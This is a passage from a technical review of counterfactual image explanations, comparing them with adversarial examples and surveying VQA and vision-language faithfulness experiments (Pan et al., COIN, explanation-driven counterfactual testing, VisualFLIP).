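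$$\lambda < \frac{\|w\|^2}{2s}$$

The table shows this calculation for $\|w\| = 4.6$ and $\lambda = 1.5$. It also shows the edit under two prediction losses from the previous section: the logit margin and the negated cross-entropy that Pan and colleagues used.

| Probability of "yellow" before the edit | Shortest flip | Edit with the score as loss | Edit with the logit margin | Edit with negated cross-entropy |
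|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.22 | 1.53 | 0.22 | 1.53 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 0.02 (no flip) |
| 99.99% | 2.00 | 1.53 (no flip) | 1.53 (no flip) | 0.0002 (no flip) |

With the score as the loss, the edit to the easy image is seven times longer than necessary, while the model's answer doesn't change on the image it is most confident about. The margin removes the over-editing because its gradient vanishes at the boundary, but the condition for a flip stays the same. Negated cross-entropy does worst here. It over-edits the easy image as much as the score does, and it barely changes the other two because its gradient is small while the model is confident.

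A generator can make edits of different sizes for different images, but it learns by minimising this same loss, so with enough capacity it would settle on these lengths. The search by Wachter and colleagues avoids the problem by raising the weight on the prediction loss separately for each input. Goldwasser and Hooker use no such weight. They move an image's latent code in the direction that raises the desired output, decode it after each step and stop once the output reaches its target, so harder images get more steps. Their procedure doesn't penalise distance, but they suggest limiting the number of steps to exclude results too distant to recognise.

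### An untouched copy satisfies two losses out of three

An unedited copy of the image already has low distance and discriminator losses, so an edit reduces the total loss only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the other two combined.

For the earlier image at 99%, removing the whole logit margin lowers the prediction loss by 4.6 if the margin has a weight of 1. The recolouring adds a distance penalty of 1,200 times the distance weight, so its total loss can be lower than the untouched copy's only if that weight is below 4.6/1,200, or about 0.0038. At that weight, the invisible noise adds a distance penalty of only 0.0038. For the recolouring to have a lower total loss than the noise as well, the discriminator loss has to be about 4.6 higher for the noise. If that loss is $-\log D$ with a weight of 1, the noisy image's probability of being real has to be about a hundredth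 of the recoloured one's.

A lower distance weight makes the discriminator's task easier but also allows changes to the road, the sky and other buses. Small edits therefore depend on a strong distance loss, while visible edits depend on a weak one and a good discriminator. No choice of weights makes the edit both small and visible for every image as long as the model's answer depends on changes that people can't see.

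### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

If the nearest image with a different answer is usually an adversarial example, then "counterfactual" and "adversarial example" may be two names for the same thing. Wachter and colleagues agreed, calling an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". But they argued that such images fail as explanations because work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which favor small changes to many variables, and because the resulting images did not come from a possible world.

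Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. They counter the first with attacks that change one pixel, an edit that is sparse and visible to a person but explains nothing. They counter the second with adversarial images that still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. Such images can physically exist, so they are not impossible.

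Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. "Your income would have to be £45,000" explains a refused loan because the applicant understands what income is. A computer handles a list of pixel values in the same way as a list of incomes, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to a person. Browne and Swift conclude that image explanations need meaningful features, perhaps ones found inside the network. In their hypothetical example, a picture would have been classified as a "car" instead of a "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They admit that such units may be rare. Researchers have found one that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

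Freiesleben objects that meaning can't be the defining difference, because attacks also exist on meaningful inputs. In his example, a loan applicant claims to own two more pets than she does, and the lender's model approves the loan. He proposes the true label instead. Imagine a classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, since some picture of a 9 is the nearest one to a given 3 that gets another answer. It has no adversarial examples, because nothing fools it. The two concepts must therefore differ. He keeps the usual definition of a counterfactual and defines an adversarial example $a$ by three conditions:

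$$d(x, a) < \epsilon, \quad f(a) \neq f(x), \quad f(a) \neq y_{\text{true}}(a)$$

An adversarial example must make the model answer wrongly, but a counterfactual need not. A counterfactual must also be the nearest input that changes the answer, whereas an adversarial example only has to be near enough. Freiesleben defends the nearest-input requirement with another loan example. If an explanation changes the applicant's gender along with a feature that matters to the decision, she may wrongly believe that her gender affected it. Unnecessary edits to an image mislead in the same way.

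The argument from the perfect classifier establishes that the concepts differ, but the definitions give an odd result for the yellow bus. Under L2, the noisy copy is the nearest image with a new answer, and that answer is wrong, so the copy is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. The bus repainted white is neither, because it is not the nearest such image and "white" is correct. Freiesleben leaves open, as an empirical question, whether a better distance measure would produce fewer adversarial examples.

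The true label is also a poor test of whether an edit is useful. An edit that flips the answer by making a watermark more opaque can count as adversarial, because the new answer is wrong, but it shows a developer what is wrong with the model. The edit is explanatory because a person can see the change and name it. This view is closer to Browne and Swift's position, although people can interpret an edited picture without any labelled units inside the network.

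Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, leave the definitions aside and compare what the algorithms return. One of the attacks they study, DeepFool, repeats the step $\delta^{*}$ from the linear example until the answer changes. For a linear score with a squared prediction loss, the search by Wachter and colleagues gives

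$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\, w$$

where $m$ is the gap between the target score and the current one, and $\lambda$ is here the weight on squared distance. Both edits point along $w$ and can differ only in length. With a target score of zero, the difference between them is

$$\frac{|s|}{\|w\|} \cdot \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}$$

For the image at 99% and $\lambda = 1.5$, this is 0.07 on an edit of length 1. It shrinks as the score approaches zero, which fits the paper's finding that the methods agree most near the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues also give a positive weight at which the two edits should coincide exactly, but that value doesn't satisfy their formula, and the match becomes exact only as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

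They prove a similar result for two methods that search in the latent space of a generative model: C-CHVAE, published as a way to generate counterfactuals, and NAE, published as an attack. If both methods use the same generator and encoder and may change every feature, they solve the same problem. Their outputs then differ by at most $L(r_1 + r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances the two searches cover in latent space and $L$ is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance.

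Pawelczyk and colleagues ran their experiments on records of loans, incomes and defendants. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and correlated the rankings. With neural networks on two of the datasets, the correlation between Wachter and colleagues' search and two gradient attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97, and between the two latent-space methods it was 0.98 or higher. Correlations between a gradient method and a latent-space method were lower, between 0.63 and 0.74. On this evidence, the space in which a method searches affects the result more than whether it was designed to explain the model or to fool it. None of the data were images, but the linear derivation does not depend on the type of input.

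### When the adversarial example is realistic

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, requiring realism should help, because a good enough discriminator would reject them and leave only proper counterfactuals. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial examples do lie off the manifold. They built a dataset of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they knew the process that generated the images, they could find the nearest image it could produce to any given picture.

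For ordinary adversarial examples, the nearest image on the manifold was almost always the original. The perturbation therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle, and its full length measured how unrealistic the image had become. Results on handwritten characters were similar, although the researchers could only approximate the manifold for those images. These results support using a realism loss, since the perturbations in these tests did leave the manifold of real images. However, the discriminator must still detect a departure that may be smaller than one grey level per pixel value.

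But Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. They define one as an image $\tilde{x}$, made from an image with label $y$, such that

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of labels. To find them, they changed the latent code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(f(\text{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq 0.3$$

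Here $z$ is the code of the original, $\text{dec}$ is the decoder that draws the image and $L$ is the classifier's loss. A separate decoder for each class was meant to keep the true label fixed. Apart from that restriction, this is very close to searching for a counterfactual in latent space. Goldwasser and Hooker say their own method essentially produces "an adversarial example on the data manifold".

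On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they changed the pixels more. The search for them removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas an ordinary attack added noise. More training data made the classifiers less vulnerable to on-manifold examples but not to ordinary attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that these examples are generalisation errors, meaning that the model misclassifies images of a kind it should handle.

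The missing collar is useful to someone seeking an explanation because it shows a visible feature the classifier depended on, even though the classifier's new answer is wrong. Realism can therefore make an adversarial example understandable without making its new answer correct.

A realistic edit is not always readable, though. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), the data are points on spheres, and a point's class depends only on its distance from the centre. The attack moves a point along its own sphere, so the point stays perfectly realistic and keeps its true class. Stutz and colleagues cite this toy experiment as an earlier discovery of on-manifold errors. A perfect realism loss would not penalise any of these points, yet they show no recognisable change, such as a missing collar, that would explain the model's new answer.

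*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) gives the most favourable estimate of how many adversarial examples a perfect realism loss would remove. The researchers trained a classifier on 66 million artificial images generated by a process they controlled. Ordinary adversarial examples were still common, but restricting the search to the manifold of images the process could produce made the attack over 90% less effective. The images that remained vulnerable were closer to the true boundary between classes and harder for people to classify.

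*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found the opposite with approximate manifolds: on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. The approximation probably explains part of the disagreement, since an imperfect generator can leave the real manifold or change the true label without anyone noticing. The amount of training data may also explain part of it. Photographs are closer to the less favourable case, because nobody knows their manifold and no dataset covers it densely.

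Attacks on photographs also suggest that realistic errors can show what a classifier relies on. *NatADiff* (2025) used a diffusion model to make realistic images that ImageNet classifiers get wrong. In the classifiers' feature space, the images formed clusters between the true class and the wrong one. The paper links this to a reliance on contextual cues, which become more common as an image approaches the boundary. Counterfactual images are meant to reveal such cues, and can do so if the edit makes them visible.

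Newer generators have not removed the conflict. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports results on photographs of faces. Two diffusion-based methods, DiME and ACE, flip most of the model's answers through faint changes, while the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer flips them reliably but often produces images that don't look like real faces.

### Why robust models are easier to explain

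All of this assumes that an invisible edit can flip the answer. According to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), that is typical of undefended models, on which attacks often produce imperceptible noise and no meaningful change. The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst nearby version of each training image:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

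In the linear example, this means making $|s|/\|w\|$ larger for images the model classifies correctly. Suppose training removed every weight outside the 50-by-50 patch and set all 7,500 weights inside it to 0.0015. For an image with a score of 4.6, the smallest edit that flips the answer would then change each pixel value in the patch by 0.4, for a length of 34.6. This edit is the recolouring, so it would be visible, and it would also be realistic if the new colour occurs in real images. The gradient would point directly to it, and the three losses would no longer conflict.

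Real robust models fall well short of this. Oueslati and colleagues note that they give more coherent counterfactuals than standard models but are often considerably less accurate. Stutz and colleagues doubt that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. On their letter images, adversarial training reached normal accuracy with roughly one and a half to two times as much training data, though a hospital may be unable to collect twice as many labelled scans.

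Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, go further and train the model on its own counterfactuals. During training, a gradient search looks for counterfactuals for some of the examples. Completed counterfactuals enter one extra loss and unfinished ones another:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda_{\text{div}}\left[E(x^{+}, y^{+}) - E(x'_{\text{CE}}, y^{+})\right] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, L(x'_{\text{AE}}, y)$$

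The energy $E$ is the negative of the model's logit for the target class $y^{+}$. The middle term falls when real examples $x^{+}$ of that class get a higher logit than the completed counterfactuals $x'_{\text{CE}}$, so training lowers the target-class logit of implausible counterfactuals. The last term trains the model to keep the original label at $x'_{\text{AE}}$, a stage of the search at which no feature has yet moved by more than a small amount. A further penalty stops the energies from growing too large.

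The researchers compared small networks trained in this way with ordinary ones on nine datasets, of which only the handwritten digits were images. They measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class. The table gives some of the results. The flip rate is the share of searches that reached the target class.

| Dataset | Reduction in implausibility | Flip rate, ordinary training | Flip rate, counterfactual training |
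|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (synthetic) | 58.9% | 51% | 100% |
| Adult incomes | 0.2% | 99% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults | 10.1% | 100% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all nine | 15.6% | 94% | 91% |

A second measure, which compares whole sets of examples, improved by 25.3% on average, but its result for the digits was too noisy to interpret. Robustness to gradient attacks improved clearly, and accuracy on unaltered data was mostly preserved.

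The theory predicts the fall in flip rate on two of the datasets. If training removes the small adversarial edits that flip the model's answer, a search of the same length will fail more often. Altmeyer and colleagues say that longer searches can raise the rate again. On the digits, when the researchers also kept the top and bottom rows of pixels fixed, valid edits became 35% larger. They attribute this to the small adversarial edits that can flip the ordinary network's answer. Making an edit realistic still requires a larger change in a robust model, but fewer tiny edits can flip the answer instead.

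Replacing an ordinary classifier already in use with a robust one does not explain the original, because the new model may rely on other features. Ordinary classifiers are also sensitive to invisible noise, which a clean picture of a white bus does not show. Some researchers therefore try to explain ordinary classifiers directly. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) try to do this without a robust model, by pruning the classifier's adversarial gradient and combining it with a diffusion model. The resulting explanation depends partly on which parts of the gradient the method discards.

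### What a realism loss can hide

A realism loss raises a similar problem, because it depends on a second model. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show this in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, where they compare three ways of editing a handwritten 9 so that a classifier labels it a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A second method, which relies on the classifier's own uncertainty, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches a latent space, returned a plausible 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

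All three flip the answer, so the flip can't show which one best describes the classifier. The plausible 7's shape may come mostly from the generative model, which learned what a 7 looks like from the data. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate plausibility from faithfulness. A plausible counterfactual resembles real examples of the target class, while a faithful one resembles the inputs that the classifier has learned to associate with that class. To approximate those inputs, they start from random ones and repeatedly move them towards a higher logit for the class, adding a little noise at each step. They measure unfaithfulness as the average distance between a counterfactual and the resulting samples.

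The danger is greatest when the model relies on something rare. Suppose that a classifier has learned to answer "white" either when the bus is white or when a small watermark appears in the corner, and that either edit removes the whole margin. Let white buses make up 10% of the data and watermarked pictures 0.01%. If a generator makes the same edit to every picture and the pictures otherwise match the data, the best discriminator from the previous section gives them a probability of

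$$D^{*} = \frac{q}{q + 1}$$

where $q$ is the share of real pictures that have the feature. The losses below use a distance weight of 0.0038, as before, and a weight of 1 on $-\log D$. The bus covers 50 by 50 pixels and the watermark 20 by 20, and each edit changes every value it covers by 0.4.

| Edit | Share of real pictures | Distance loss | Discriminator loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White bus | 10% | 4.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
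| Watermark | 0.01% | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Watermark, if more common | 1% | 0.7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The watermark is the smaller edit and flips the answer just as well, but the generator would paint the bus. A person seeing the result would conclude that the classifier judges buses by their paint and would never learn about the watermark. If 1% of the real pictures in the discriminator's data had a watermark, the generator would add one instead, even though the classifier is the same. If none of them had a watermark, the loss for adding one would have no upper limit.

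A shortcut that affects one picture in ten thousand may seem unimportant, but it may affect a far larger share once the model is deployed, for instance after a hospital buys a scanner that watermarks its images. Lowering the realism weight would bring the watermark back into the counterfactuals, along with the invisible noise.

Altmeyer and colleagues respond by taking the realism loss from the model being explained. Their method, ECCCo, adds the classifier's energy for the target class to the usual losses, so its counterfactuals are only as plausible as the classifier allows. An unrealistic result is then evidence that the classifier has learned the class poorly. This is useful to a developer looking for faults, but may be of little use to a doctor who needs to read the image.

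## Experiments on models that answer questions about images

A question about an image determines which part an edit should change, so question-answering models are a demanding test for counterfactual images. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), an early approach, used no editing and instead trained a model to answer a question about a photograph and then pick out a similar photograph for which it would answer differently. A retrieved photograph is always realistic but, like the white coach on the motorway in the first section, differs from the original in too many ways to explain the answer. Pan and colleagues wanted to keep the scene and change only what the question asks about.

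### Colour questions and the rest

They trained LingUNet, the generator that takes the question and the old answer as inputs, against a frozen MLB model for six passes through the first version of the VQA dataset. They then compared MLB's accuracy on the original and edited validation images.

| Questions | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited images | Drop in points | Flip rates that fit these figures |
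|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.33% | 57.64% | 6.69 | 6.7% to 78.0% |
| "What color" | 72.64% | 34.02% | 38.62 | 38.6% to 93.3% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, follows from the accuracies if each answer counts as either right or wrong. Accuracy falls only when a right answer becomes wrong, so the drop in accuracy is the lowest possible flip rate. The true rate can be higher because wrong answers can flip too. If MLB wrongly calls a yellow bus "red" and then calls the edited bus "green", the accuracy stays the same, and a wrong answer that becomes right raises it. The flip rate is highest if all the wrong answers, 35.67% of the total, became right. At least 21.97% of the images must then have kept their right answer, so at most 78.0% flipped.

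Damage to the image can also lower accuracy. Pan and colleagues don't report MLB's accuracy on plain copies from the generator after its warm-up, so it's unclear how much of the overall drop comes from blur and artefacts. But blur hardly affects colour, and accuracy on colour questions fell by more than half, so the edits probably caused most of that fall.

The paper is also unclear about which answer the prediction loss makes less probable. It describes the generator's input as the ground-truth answer in one place and as the VQA model's answer in another, and the two differ for about a third of the images. If training used the ground truth, then for a yellow bus that MLB calls "red", the loss would make "yellow" less probable and could leave MLB's answer unchanged.

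The paper shows nine edits, from three questions about each of three photographs. MLB's answer changed in five of them. A person agreed with the new answer in the three colour edits, which changed a doughnut's frosting from pink to white, a skateboard wheel from green to blue and an old man's shirt from red to yellow. The other two edits behave like adversarial examples: MLB answered that a plate was next to the doughnut, where the person still saw a bag, and that the skateboard was made of plastic, which the person denied.

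Pan and colleagues suspect that the generator barely edits shapes and sizes because of the distance loss. This can only be part of the explanation. Recolouring a wheel 20 pixels across changes about 314 pixels, while enlarging it to 30 pixels across changes about 393 pixels of background. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the L2 distance is only about 12% greater for enlarging the wheel than for recolouring it.

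The intermediate images that training has to pass through may matter more. A wheel can change from green to blue in small steps that each look real and slightly lower the prediction loss. But a pixel-by-pixel average of a small wheel and a large one is a small wheel with a faint ring around it. The discriminator would penalise the ring, which would probably give MLB little information about size. Loosening the distance loss, as Pan and colleagues planned, would not remove this obstacle.

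The dog faces are a clearer sign of a weak discriminator, since they went away only after a lot of work on its training. Faint checkerboard patterns remained in some images. Realism was judged by eye, and the paper gives no score for it.

The generator also recoloured the woman's shirt because its edits aren't localised. LingUNet derives filters from the question and answer and applies them identically at every position in its feature grid. A filter that turns red cloth yellow will therefore change both shirts unless the features at each position also record whose shirt it is. The L2 loss penalises changes to either shirt, regardless of which one is relevant to the question. Pan and colleagues suggested having the generator predict a mask along with the edit, and penalising the size of the mask instead of the change in each pixel.

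### A mask from the model's own attention

Boukhers and colleagues adopted the idea of a mask in COIN, but took the mask from the explained model. They used Grad-CAM, a heat-map method that works on the last convolutional layer of a network. If $y_a$ is the logit of the predicted answer and $\phi^k$ is the layer's $k$-th feature map, with $Z$ positions, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_a}{\partial \phi^k_{ij}}, \qquad H = \max\left(\sum_k \alpha_k \phi^k,\; 0\right)$$

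Each $\alpha_k$ measures how strongly feature map $k$ raises the answer's logit, and the heat map $H$ adds up the feature maps with these weights. COIN enlarges $H$ to the size of the image and smooths it to get a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. The generator receives the mask together with the image and outputs a picture $\hat{I}$, which COIN blends with the original:

$$I' = M \odot \hat{I} + (1 - M) \odot I$$

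Where $M$ is 0 the original pixel stays, and where $M$ is 1 the generator has full control.

Both the preprint and the journal version print the masked distance loss without its second image, as $\|(1-M)\odot I - (1-M)\|_2^2$. The generator can't affect this quantity, so it must be a misprint. If the missing image is the blended one, $I'$, then substituting the blending formula gives

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \left\| M \odot (1-M) \odot (\hat{I} - I) \right\|_2^2$$

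The factor $M(1-M)$ is 0 where the mask is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 where the mask is 0.5. The loss would then restrain edits only where the attention mask has intermediate values. If the missing image is $\hat{I}$, the loss trains the generator to redraw a background that the blending mostly discards. On either reading, the blending protects the background and the distance loss adds little.

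COIN explained MUTAN, another VQA model, using 23,469 colour and shape questions from the same dataset as Pan and colleagues. It also replaced their discriminator with a patch discriminator. Of 12,096 edited images, 37.82% changed MUTAN's answer, with rates of 38.05% for colour questions and 25.45% for shape questions. These percentages imply that only about 2% of the images had shape questions, so the shape rate is based on roughly 220 images, of which about 56 changed the answer.

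Even those flips mostly explain little. In one example, MUTAN wrongly answered "triangle" for a sign on a post. A slight change of colour that left the shape roughly as it was changed the answer to "square", also wrong. In another, a smear over a kite and the sky around it changed the answer from "triangle" to "round". Boukhers and colleagues say that most of their shape edits resemble one of these two examples.

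Ninety-four people also judged 1,320 of the samples, making 2,001 judgements in total. They first saw the edited image with the question and MUTAN's new answer, and then saw it beside the original.

| Question to participants | Yes or correct | No or wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which image is the original? | 67.2% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Does the difference concern the object in the question? | 50.1% | 32.2% | 17.7% |

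Boukhers and colleagues take the first row as a sign that COIN can fool people. But among participants who made a choice, 84% picked the right image, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These participants could usually detect the edits in a direct comparison, which is a harder test for COIN than showing one image alone.

The second row is harder to interpret because the mask covers the region the model focused on, which may not be the object in the question. When MUTAN wrongly described some black flags as "red and white", Grad-CAM showed that it had focused on another part of the picture, and COIN edited that part. Participants would count this as the wrong object, but the edit may correctly explain the model's mistake. Such cases could be common, since participants judged 41.4% of MUTAN's original answers to be wrong. The mask can also miss part of an object that is too large.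 Grad-CAM then often covers only part of it, and the generator recolours a patch of the bus instead of the whole bus.

After seeing both images, participants changed their minds about MUTAN's original answer in 484 samples. Boukhers and colleagues conclude that the edits helped people understand the question and the answer. The study had no comparison group that looked a second time without seeing an edit, so some or all of these changes may have come from the second look.

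### Failed edits were slightly larger

In COIN's measurements, edits that changed the model's answer were slightly smaller on average than edits that did not, although one would expect the opposite. The table gives the average L1 distance on the validation set.

| Questions | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.0173 | 0.0176 |
| Shape | 0.0198 | 0.0212 |
| All | 0.0173 | 0.0177 |

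Boukhers and colleagues conclude that the generator had changed the failed images as much as it could. The figures show only that the two groups of edits are practically the same size. The overall difference is 0.0004, about a tenth of the standard deviation, though with thousands of images it is probably not due to chance.

This is roughly what the linear example predicts when the score itself is the loss. One loss weight then gives every image an edit of the same length, and the answer flips only if the model wasn't too confident. The result fits less well with COIN's loss, negated cross-entropy, which should leave the most confident cases almost unedited. Perhaps the generator never learned to adjust its edits to the model's confidence. Or much of the measured distance may come from imperfect copying inside the mask, which would be similar for all images. Measuring the generator's copying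 error would help to decide between these explanations.

In the journal version, Boukhers and colleagues list three reasons why an answer might not change. The model may shift its focus to another region, it may be so confident that only a larger edit than the method allows would change its answer, or it may hardly use the image at all. They treat each of these as an interpretation of the model. But a generator that is bad at finding edits would also leave the answer unchanged, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a model whose answer is hard to change. They also treat the example in which the answer about a sign went from "triangle" to "square" as informative, because it shows that MUTAN is sensitive to small changes. If both changed and unchanged answers are accepted as explanations, no result could be evidence against the method.

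Neither experiment retrains with one loss or the mask removed, so the link between each failure and its loss remains an inference. The two results also cannot be compared directly, because they explain different models and one reports an accuracy drop while the other reports a flip rate. The accuracy drop in the earlier work implies a flip rate of at least 38.6% on "what color" questions, compared with COIN's 38.05% on colour questions. These figures give no sign that the mask made flips more frequent, although it may have put the edits in better places. Neither paper tested whether edited images help people predict a model's answers, which *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) studied with a different generator.

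### Writing an instruction instead of training a generator

By 2025, researchers no longer had to train a generator for each model they wanted to explain, because image editors could carry out a written instruction such as "make the bus white and keep everything else". The models to be explained now included vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that accept images as well as text and answer in free text. Many companies offer their VLMs only as an online service, which gives no access to gradients.

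*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) presents a test that needs no gradients.

1. The VLM answers a question about an image and then explains its answer.
2. A second language model extracts the visual feature that the explanation presents as decisive and writes an instruction to change it.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction.
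4. The VLM answers and explains again from the edited image.
5. A language model acting as judge gives 1 or 0 for whether the new answer fits the edit, and 1 or 0 for whether the new explanation does. The final score is the product of the two.

In one example, the VLM said a photograph showed rugby because the ball was oval. The editor replaced the ball with a football, but the VLM still answered "rugby" and cited an oval ball, so it scored 0.

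This procedure measures whether the answer changes but does not optimise the edit to change it, so there is no pressure towards adversarial noise. However, it can test only the features that the VLM mentions.

Ding and colleagues ran it on 120 questions from OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge, with one edit per image. Average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, to 0.674 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Qwen 2.5 VL second at 0.559. Changing the image editor moved Gemini's score by about 0.02 or 0.03. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B as judge and instruction writer lowered the score to 0.555, a drop as large as Gemini's lead over Qwen 2.5 VL. Since the original judge came from the same family as the top-scoring model, the ranking is weak evidence that Gemini explains its own answers best.

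The 2025 test also assumed, often wrongly, that changing a cited feature should change the answer. One example in its instructions replaces a firefighter's hose with a cello, but a person in full turnout gear is still probably a firefighter. The example also turns the man into a woman, although the instructions require changing only one element.

The successor, in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), allows the answer to stay the same if the remaining evidence still supports it, but the new explanation must no longer cite the removed feature. For example, if a VLM recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights, the VLM may still call it a car but must not cite the headlights.

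The new test has 300 image-question pairs: 160 from OK-VQA, 80 from driving scenes and 60 on spatial relations in three dimensions. Each image gets up to two edits, the second on top of the first, and a program checks each edit. A detector and a segmentation model outline the target object. The program then aligns the images from before and after the edit and counts the changed pixels. To pass, an edit must change more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it. The program retries each failed edit once. About a fifth of these then pass, and the test drops the rest.

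All six VLMs had substantial gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash again came first with 0.60, followed by GLM-4.6V with 0.57, and Gemma3-27B came last with 0.44. Spatial questions were the hardest for every model, with Gemini scoring only 0.43. Answers generally fitted the edited image more often than explanations did, so some VLMs updated an answer while still citing evidence that was no longer in the image. Over five complete runs, Gemini averaged 0.578 with a standard deviation of 0.036, so its lead over GLM-4.6V is hard to distinguish from noise.

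Two people also reviewed 128 edits with Gemini's responses. One could score 100 and the other 112; the remaining cases were invalid, impossible to assess or incomplete. On the 100 that both could score, they agreed 88 times, and the automatic score matched their shared verdict in 83 of those 88. The automatic judge is therefore about as reliable as a person on cases that people find clear. However, replacing it with GPT-5.2 lowered Gemini's score by about 0.07, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

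### Pairs in which the right answer changes

In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave out explanations and choose the edits themselves. Each of their 687 pairs has two images and one question, and a small change to the image changes the right answer. The change may add an object, alter a printed number, move a shape or reverse a rule. A program drew 515 of the pairs from templates, so both answers are known exactly and the images have no editing artefacts. For the other 172, an image generator edited diagrams from existing mathematics problems.

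The main measure is the collapse rate:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{pairs with at least one right answer and the same answer to both images}}{\text{pairs with at least one right answer}}$$

Leaving out pairs in which the model got both answers wrong separates failure to update an answer from inability to solve the problem. The table shows some of the 24 models. The last column gives results when the second image followed the first in the same conversation. That column uses a slightly different denominator, so only large differences between the columns are meaningful.

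| Model | Both answers right | Collapse rate, separate queries | Collapse rate, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 23.3% | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 45.3% | 27.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 57.2% | 13.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (2026) | 80.2% | 6.8% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 81.2% | 7.3% | 14.2% |

When given each image separately, the best models of early 2026 rarely kept the same answer after a decisive change. In conversation, several of them did so much more often. Tools for cropping or zooming in on the image did not help by themselves. Five models with such tools, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, solved 7% to 11% of pairs, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself.

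A low collapse rate can also be misleading. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest rate, 2.9%, but solved only 41.6% of the pairs because it changed its answers without getting both right. An empty answer also never counts as a collapse, so models whose responses are often cut off look better than they should.

On selected templates, Zhu and colleagues changed more and more of the elements that determined the answer. The collapse rate fell as the change grew, so models most often missed small edits that should have changed their answers. This effect of edit size does not appear in COIN's figures. These newer models sometimes keep an answer they should change, whereas the old VQA models wrongly changed their answers after edits too faint to see. The two results are compatible because the old edits came from a gradient search for the model's weak points and the new ones did not.

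The researchers also made edits of the same size in parts of the image that were irrelevant to the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the decisive edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. The figures for GPT-5-mini were 81% and 40%. About half of GPT-5-mini's 81% may therefore reflect instability rather than good use of the evidence, which testing only the decisive edits would not have revealed.

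### Edited pairs as training data

When an edit changes the correct answer, the new answer serves as a label, so the edited image can also be used to train a model. Ding and colleagues edited the number of axles on vehicles in 48 driving scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 69.0% of the original questions correctly and 34.5% of the edited ones. Neither percentage matches a whole number of scenes out of 48, so they may be averages or come from a different count. The model's initial training loss was four times as high on the edited images. Ding and colleagues say this makes the images a strong training signal, but they did not test whether training on them improves the model's explanations.

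Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*. For a multiple-choice question, a language model picked a wrong option that one local edit to the image could make correct, and wrote the instruction for that edit. An image editor completed 4,396 of the 5,079 candidate edits, and another model accepted 2,959 of those. The researchers trained on 2,365 of the resulting pairs and tested on the other 594.

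Their method is distillation, in which a student model learns to match the word probabilities of a teacher. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that also received a hint about the answer. Besides matching the teacher on the original image $A$ and on the edited image $B$, the student had to match how the teacher's probabilities differ between the two:

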